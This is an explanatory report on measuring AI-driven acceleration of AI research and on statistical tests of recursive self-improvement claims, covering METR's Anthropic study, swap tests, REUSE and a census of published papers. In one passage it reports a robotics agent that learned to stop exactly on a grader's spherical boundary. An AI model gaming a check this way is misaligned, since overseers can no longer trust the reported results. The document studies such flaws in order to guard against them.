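A benchmark task comes with a question and usually a way to recognise a good answer. In research, someone also has to decide which experiments would settle the question and whether the results support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be hard on a paper that answers their question differently, though they also know better than most reviewers which results would be convincing.

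The laboratories report heavy use of AI in their own research. Favaro and Clark write in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude produced over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in the work, so an error in how Claude rates itself could affect the estimate.

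OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims by March 2028 to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

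None of these figures directly measures how much faster research is going. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate this from another Anthropic figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that if each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output.

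A Cobb-Douglas model, a common way for economists to combine inputs, shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose coding makes up 40% of research work, the other work stays constant, and extra code can partly substitute for it. Eight times the code then multiplies output by $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the factor is only $4^{0.4} \approx 1.7$. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

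Asking researchers how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case on the risks of automated research. METR considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and because earlier METR studies had shown that people estimate such effects badly.

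### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR later studied the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it used Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published its report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The main result, as quoted by The Indian Express, is that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more than statistical error, METR judges overall that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

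The change in pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which METR calls uncertain. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

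That would help to reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's own. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. A total acceleration of 1.9 times, only part of it due to AI, is consistent with that finding. METR also had newer data. According to Infobae, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's number is higher because it includes unreleased models. The two organisations therefore disagree less about the measurements than the headlines suggest, though METR attributes a large share of the acceleration to AI.

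METR points out several weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Most seriously, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%.

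In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the estimate little weight, because people answered without much thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

### Whether strong parts make a reliable whole

METR's findings describe people working with AI assistants. CNA reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. One possible explanation, from Wu and colleagues' survey of AI4AI (the use of AI to build AI), is that strong components don't combine into a reliable system.

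If a project has ten stages and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 60% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the faults at each stage, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the project about 90%. But if the checker can't detect the kinds of faults the first AI makes, the project's success rate stays at about 60%. How well the parts work together therefore depends on how independent the checks are, as well as on how good each part is.

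Some results go the other way. Alibaba's trained model and scaffold did better together than the model alone, and the Red Queen system's code reviewer seems to have helped its programmer. The final tasks in both cases had clear tests, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such test for whether a paper was convincing. Their failure may have come from one weak part, such as judging which evidence a claim needs, rather than from combining parts. Giving the agents a human-written research plan and leaving the rest to them would help distinguish these two explanations.

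In all these systems, people still make the decisions that define success. Alibaba's reviewers approve each new set of training data, and people take part in release-critical decisions before any change reaches users. In MASS, people chose the kinds of task, the number of cycles and the outside judges. Iacob and colleagues picked the human-labelled data used to select graders, and the search can't edit the code that keeps the scores.

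## How to test whether AI caused the improvement

METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is uncertain partly because nobody can run the company again without AI. But researchers can rerun an improvement loop and change one part while keeping the rest the same. The experiment they need depends on what they want to claim.

### Five claims that need different evidence

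Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims in their study of how researchers test self-improving systems. The evidence for these claims usually involves an audit, a test whose tasks and graders were not used to choose which changes to keep.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | An audit of the first and last versions, with the same budget for each | A higher score on the tests that guided the loop |
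| Gains accumulate over rounds | The same audit, repeated after several rounds | An audit at the end only |
| The loop works again | Two or more complete runs from the same start, each with an audit | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| The improver got better | An earlier and a later improver, applied to the same system with the same budget | A better final system, or an improver that can edit itself |
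| The improver's gains grow | That comparison repeated over time, with the total cost | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

One of these claims can be true without the others. A loop might make all its progress in the first round every time someone runs it, so the gains are repeatable but don't accumulate across rounds. An improver might get better while the scores level off, because the system it works on has little room left to improve.

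Random edits can improve a program if a good test selects the best ones, so proving that the final system is better doesn't show what caused the improvement.

### How luck can look like progress

Suppose a model proposes 20 new versions of an agent, and all perform the same as the original, which solves 50% of tasks. If the test has 625 pass-or-fail tasks, random noise gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The 20 scores will scatter around 50%, and the highest will be about 53.7% on average. Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring version and reports that score will claim a gain of about 3.7 points that doesn't exist.

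In general, the best of $n$ equally good versions looks better than it is by

$$\sigma\, m_n$$

on average, where $\sigma$ is the noise and $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, $m_n$ is about 1.87, and for 100 it is about 2.51. A test with only 100 tasks has noise of about 5 points, so the best of 20 versions would look 9.3 points better than it is. The formula assumes that the versions' errors are independent. Versions that face the same tasks tend to share errors, which makes the false gain smaller.

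Random variation in scores can also look like steady progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that a loop that accepts every proposal that beats the best score so far will accept 4.2 out of 99 on average, even if no proposal makes a real difference.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites the code of a research agent. In its main run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Two further runs accepted two and four. The average is 4.3, so the count is weak evidence that AIDE² improved the agent. It isn't evidence against AIDE² either, because rewrites often make an agent worse, which lowers the number that luck alone would produce. The final agent's results are much stronger evidence, since it matched or beat a human-engineered one on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run.

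### Retesting, rerunning and matching the budget

The simplest way to correct for lucky selection is to retest the chosen version on tasks that nobody has used to make a choice. In the example with 20 versions, its score would fall back to 50% on average. Researchers can't also use these tasks to pick settings or decide which round's system to report, because each such choice is another chance to select a lucky score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

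Testing on new tasks doesn't correct for a faulty grader. In the robotics study mentioned earlier, the changes that never led to a completed task had passed trials on new scenes and on a held-out task. The program that checked whether the robot had reached its target used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

The same problem arises when the grader is a model. Let $b$ be the amount by which the loop's own judge overrates a system, and let $\lambda$ be the share of that bias that the audit's grader also has. On average,

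$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

If the judge overrates the final system by 6 points more than it overrated the first, and the audit's grader shares half that bias, the audit overstates the gain by 3 points. Zhou's experiment showed that choosing a grader from another model family doesn't guarantee a small $\lambda$. To estimate $\lambda$, researchers have to compare the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that checks the same property or a panel of experts.

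Rerunning the whole improvement loop shows whether its success depended on one lucky series of edits. Testing a finished agent five times can't show this, because all five tests measure the result of the same edits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a medical system, MedForge-RSI, whose best result from a single run often did not recur.

A loop also needs a baseline that uses the same budget in a simpler way. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks in one attempt, and the loop turns it into an agent that makes three attempts, runs reliable tests and submits an attempt that passes. If the attempts are independent, the new agent solves $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ of tasks. The original agent would do as well with three attempts and the same tests, so the improvement comes from retrying, and the individual attempts are no better.

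Improving the AI that proposes changes uses computation that the original AI could have used to make more proposals, so the test needs a separate baseline in which the original AI does that.

### Accepting changes when the test tasks are reused

New tasks cost money, so most loops use the same ones in every round. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why such a loop accepts changes that don't help. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and testing over many rounds gives more chances for error. The proposer also receives earlier results, so its later candidates can adapt to quirks of those tasks. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests but assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data.

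Their method, REUSE, hides the scores. The proposer learns only which candidate the system accepted, if any, though it can study as many separate development tasks as it likes. Information about the test can then reach the proposer only through these decisions. If the loop has accepted $p$ changes in the first $t-1$ rounds, with $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories of decisions. REUSE allows for every comparison that could arise in any of them. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of any error in the whole run, each comparison gets

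$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates per round, the allowance is about 0.0016 in the first round and, after three accepted changes, about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in round 100. Later candidates therefore need a much larger gain to be accepted. With 2,000 test tasks, if the old and new versions get different results on 10% of them, REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 2.7 points in round 1 and one of about 6 points in round 100. This stricter threshold gives at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement.

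Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. A set of 50,000 examples that no method ever saw then showed which accepted changes had really helped. These are the results of 30 runs with 2,000 reused test examples:

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final improvement, in points |
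|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best candidate if it beats the current program | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Keep a population of the best programs | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Require each candidate to pass an ordinary significance test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the allowed error equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The population method had the highest rate of false acceptances, at 20.7%. REUSE had none and still improved the program about as much as the best alternative. It did far better than dividing the allowed error equally among rounds, probably because it uses more of that error in early rounds, when large improvements are still easy to find.

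But taking the best candidate produced an equally good final program, despite 75 false acceptances. Someone who only wants a good program may not need REUSE. It matters more for claiming that each change helped or for counting the improvements.

The experiment also covers just one task, with thousands of test examples that take little compute to run. On an agent benchmark with 100 tasks, if two versions got different results on 20% of the tasks, REUSE would require a gain of about 17 points even in the first round.

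### Removing one AI contribution at a time

Once an audit has established that a system improved, an ablation can test whether the AI's contribution mattered. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method, and the right replacement depends on the AI's role.

To test the effect of learning experience supplied by an AI, researchers can train the same model on the same number of examples from another source. Comparison with human-written examples shows whether the AI's examples are as good as the usual alternative. Comparison with randomly chosen examples, or ones from an untrained generator, shows whether careful selection or generation added anything. Suppose a model scores 40% before training, 52% after training on AI-selected examples and 49% after training on random ones. Training on random examples would account for 9 of the 12 points gained, and the AI's selection for the other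 3. R-Zero includes both kinds of comparison, one with problems labelled by people and one with an untrained Challenger.

To test whether feedback caused the improvement, researchers can shuffle the scores, so that training uses the same numbers but assigns them to outputs at random. In a GRPO group where one of four attempts is right, the correct attempt normally gets an advantage of 1.73. After shuffling, it gets 1.73 a quarter of the time and −0.58 otherwise, which averages zero. If the model improves just as much with shuffled scores, the judge's assessment of each output didn't cause the improvement. The model may have only learned the answer format. In a search over agent code, the equivalent test is to accept edits at random, at the usual rate.

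When an AI proposes changes to a system, researchers can test whether letting the proposer itself change was worthwhile by freezing it, so that the original version makes every edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about three-fifths of the gain remained when the proposer was frozen. To find out whether the proposals helped at all, researchers have to replace them with edits that can't help and see how much the reported score still rises.

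When an AI fills several roles, the effect of removing one can depend on the others. In *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with SpecRSI, which starts editing new versions of an agent before it has fully tested their predecessors. One part plans how to divide the budget between editing and testing, and another trains the improver on the results of completed searches. Compared with a simple search and an untrained improver, planning alone added 0.70 points, training alone added 0.80 and both together added 2.00.

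Training added 0.80 points without the planner and 1.30 with it. The extra half point could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.52. Researchers can look for such an interaction by testing all four combinations, but not by only removing one part from the full system.

### The swap test

Freezing the proposer can't show that a later improver is better than an earlier one. As a loop runs, both the improver and the system it works on change, and some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Matching the starting scores wouldn't prevent this error, because A and B already have the same score.

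The swap test removes the problem by having both improvers start from exactly the same system, with the same budget. If $g(s, I)$ is the audited gain that improver $I$ produces from system $s$, the quantity of interest is

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) - g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

MetaRSI, which revises its own methods of improvement, tested its original and updated improvers on separate copies of one system. The original improver raised its copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other copy's score by 7.2. To show that such gains grow, researchers would have to repeat the test with successive improvers and find that the difference widens.

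AIDE²'s developers also ran a swap test. In the original run, a human-engineered agent rewrote a simpler research agent over 50 rounds, and the best version came from round 47. The developers then gave that version the job of rewriting and compared it with the human-engineered agent. Each did three runs of 50 rounds, all starting from the round-47 agent's code.

Runs driven by the round-47 agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, and runs driven by the human-engineered agent ended at 0.782. The round-47 agent's runs got close to their final grade after about 20 rounds, while the human-engineered agent's runs took about 40, which might mean that the round-47 agent improves agents faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive because the runs varied and each agent drove only three.

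More runs would show whether the agents differ, but the original 100-round run took eight days. If final grades had a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs (an assumed figure), a test would need about 16 runs with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01.

SpecRSI's result is clearer. From the same starting agent, the original improver raised the score by 5.7 points and the trained one by 6.9. The difference was 1.20 points (95% confidence interval 1.112 to 1.288), and the trained improver did better in all five pairs of runs. However, Xu and colleagues note that these are gains within the search, so they were measured with the same checks used to choose the winning agents. Luck in selection probably inflates both figures, and training may have taught the improver to find changes that suit those checks. The interval is also surprisingly narrow. Xu and colleagues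 also used five seeds to compare the full method with the simple search, and the interval for that 2.00-point difference was 0.452 to 3.548.

Over 20 rounds, SpecRSI's gains totaled 42.1 points when its improver kept learning and 21.2 when the improver stayed frozen. This comparison supports letting the improver learn, but it isn't a series of swap tests because the two sets of runs produced different agents along the way.

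Swap tests are harder to run on robots, where each attempt takes time and wears out hardware. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found no study of physical systems that had isolated gains due to recursion. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, they propose a two-round experiment that could do so.

### How often researchers run these tests

Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted how often published studies report such evidence. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 qualified because they ran an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. Ninety of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. More than half of the 173 papers had appeared since the start of September.

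The researchers recorded 30 features of each study, including its claims, tests and graders. Among the 90 studies, they found the following:

| Reported evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks, even if only partly separate | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies claiming that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 (60%) |
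| A baseline with the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more complete runs with audits | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control such as shuffled feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| A swap test with a matched budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some comparison. Three started both improvers from the same system but didn't report matching budgets. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator. The proposed method won in 22 of the 23 studies, which is suspiciously often. Researchers may be less likely to publish comparisons that their method loses.

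The four studies with a matched swap test are STOP, MetaRSI, MASS and Sivia, which revises agents' skills. The transfer experiment in Hyperagents isn't a matched swap test because it moved the task agent along with the editor.

A language model did the first round of coding for the census, and people checked only part of it. When a human coder independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, the human and the model disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who didn't know which coding came from the model, sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The researchers corrected the sample, revised their rules and had an independent coder assess the improver comparisons, but for most studies no person checked the other entries.

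These errors probably make the field look more careful than it is. Of the 22 sampled studies that called their own system recursive self-improvement, 45% had tested on unused tasks and 14% had audited reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. With so few studies, those percentages are also rough, as is the four in 26, which has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 34%.

The search also missed work that uses the same methods under another name. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore examined 20 established works, from STaR to Hyperagents, most of which fell outside their search. A quarter had audited reruns and a fifth had a baseline with the same budget. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP included a matched swap test. The census counts what researchers reported, and some may have run tests that they left out of their papers. A missing test also doesn't mean that a loop failed.
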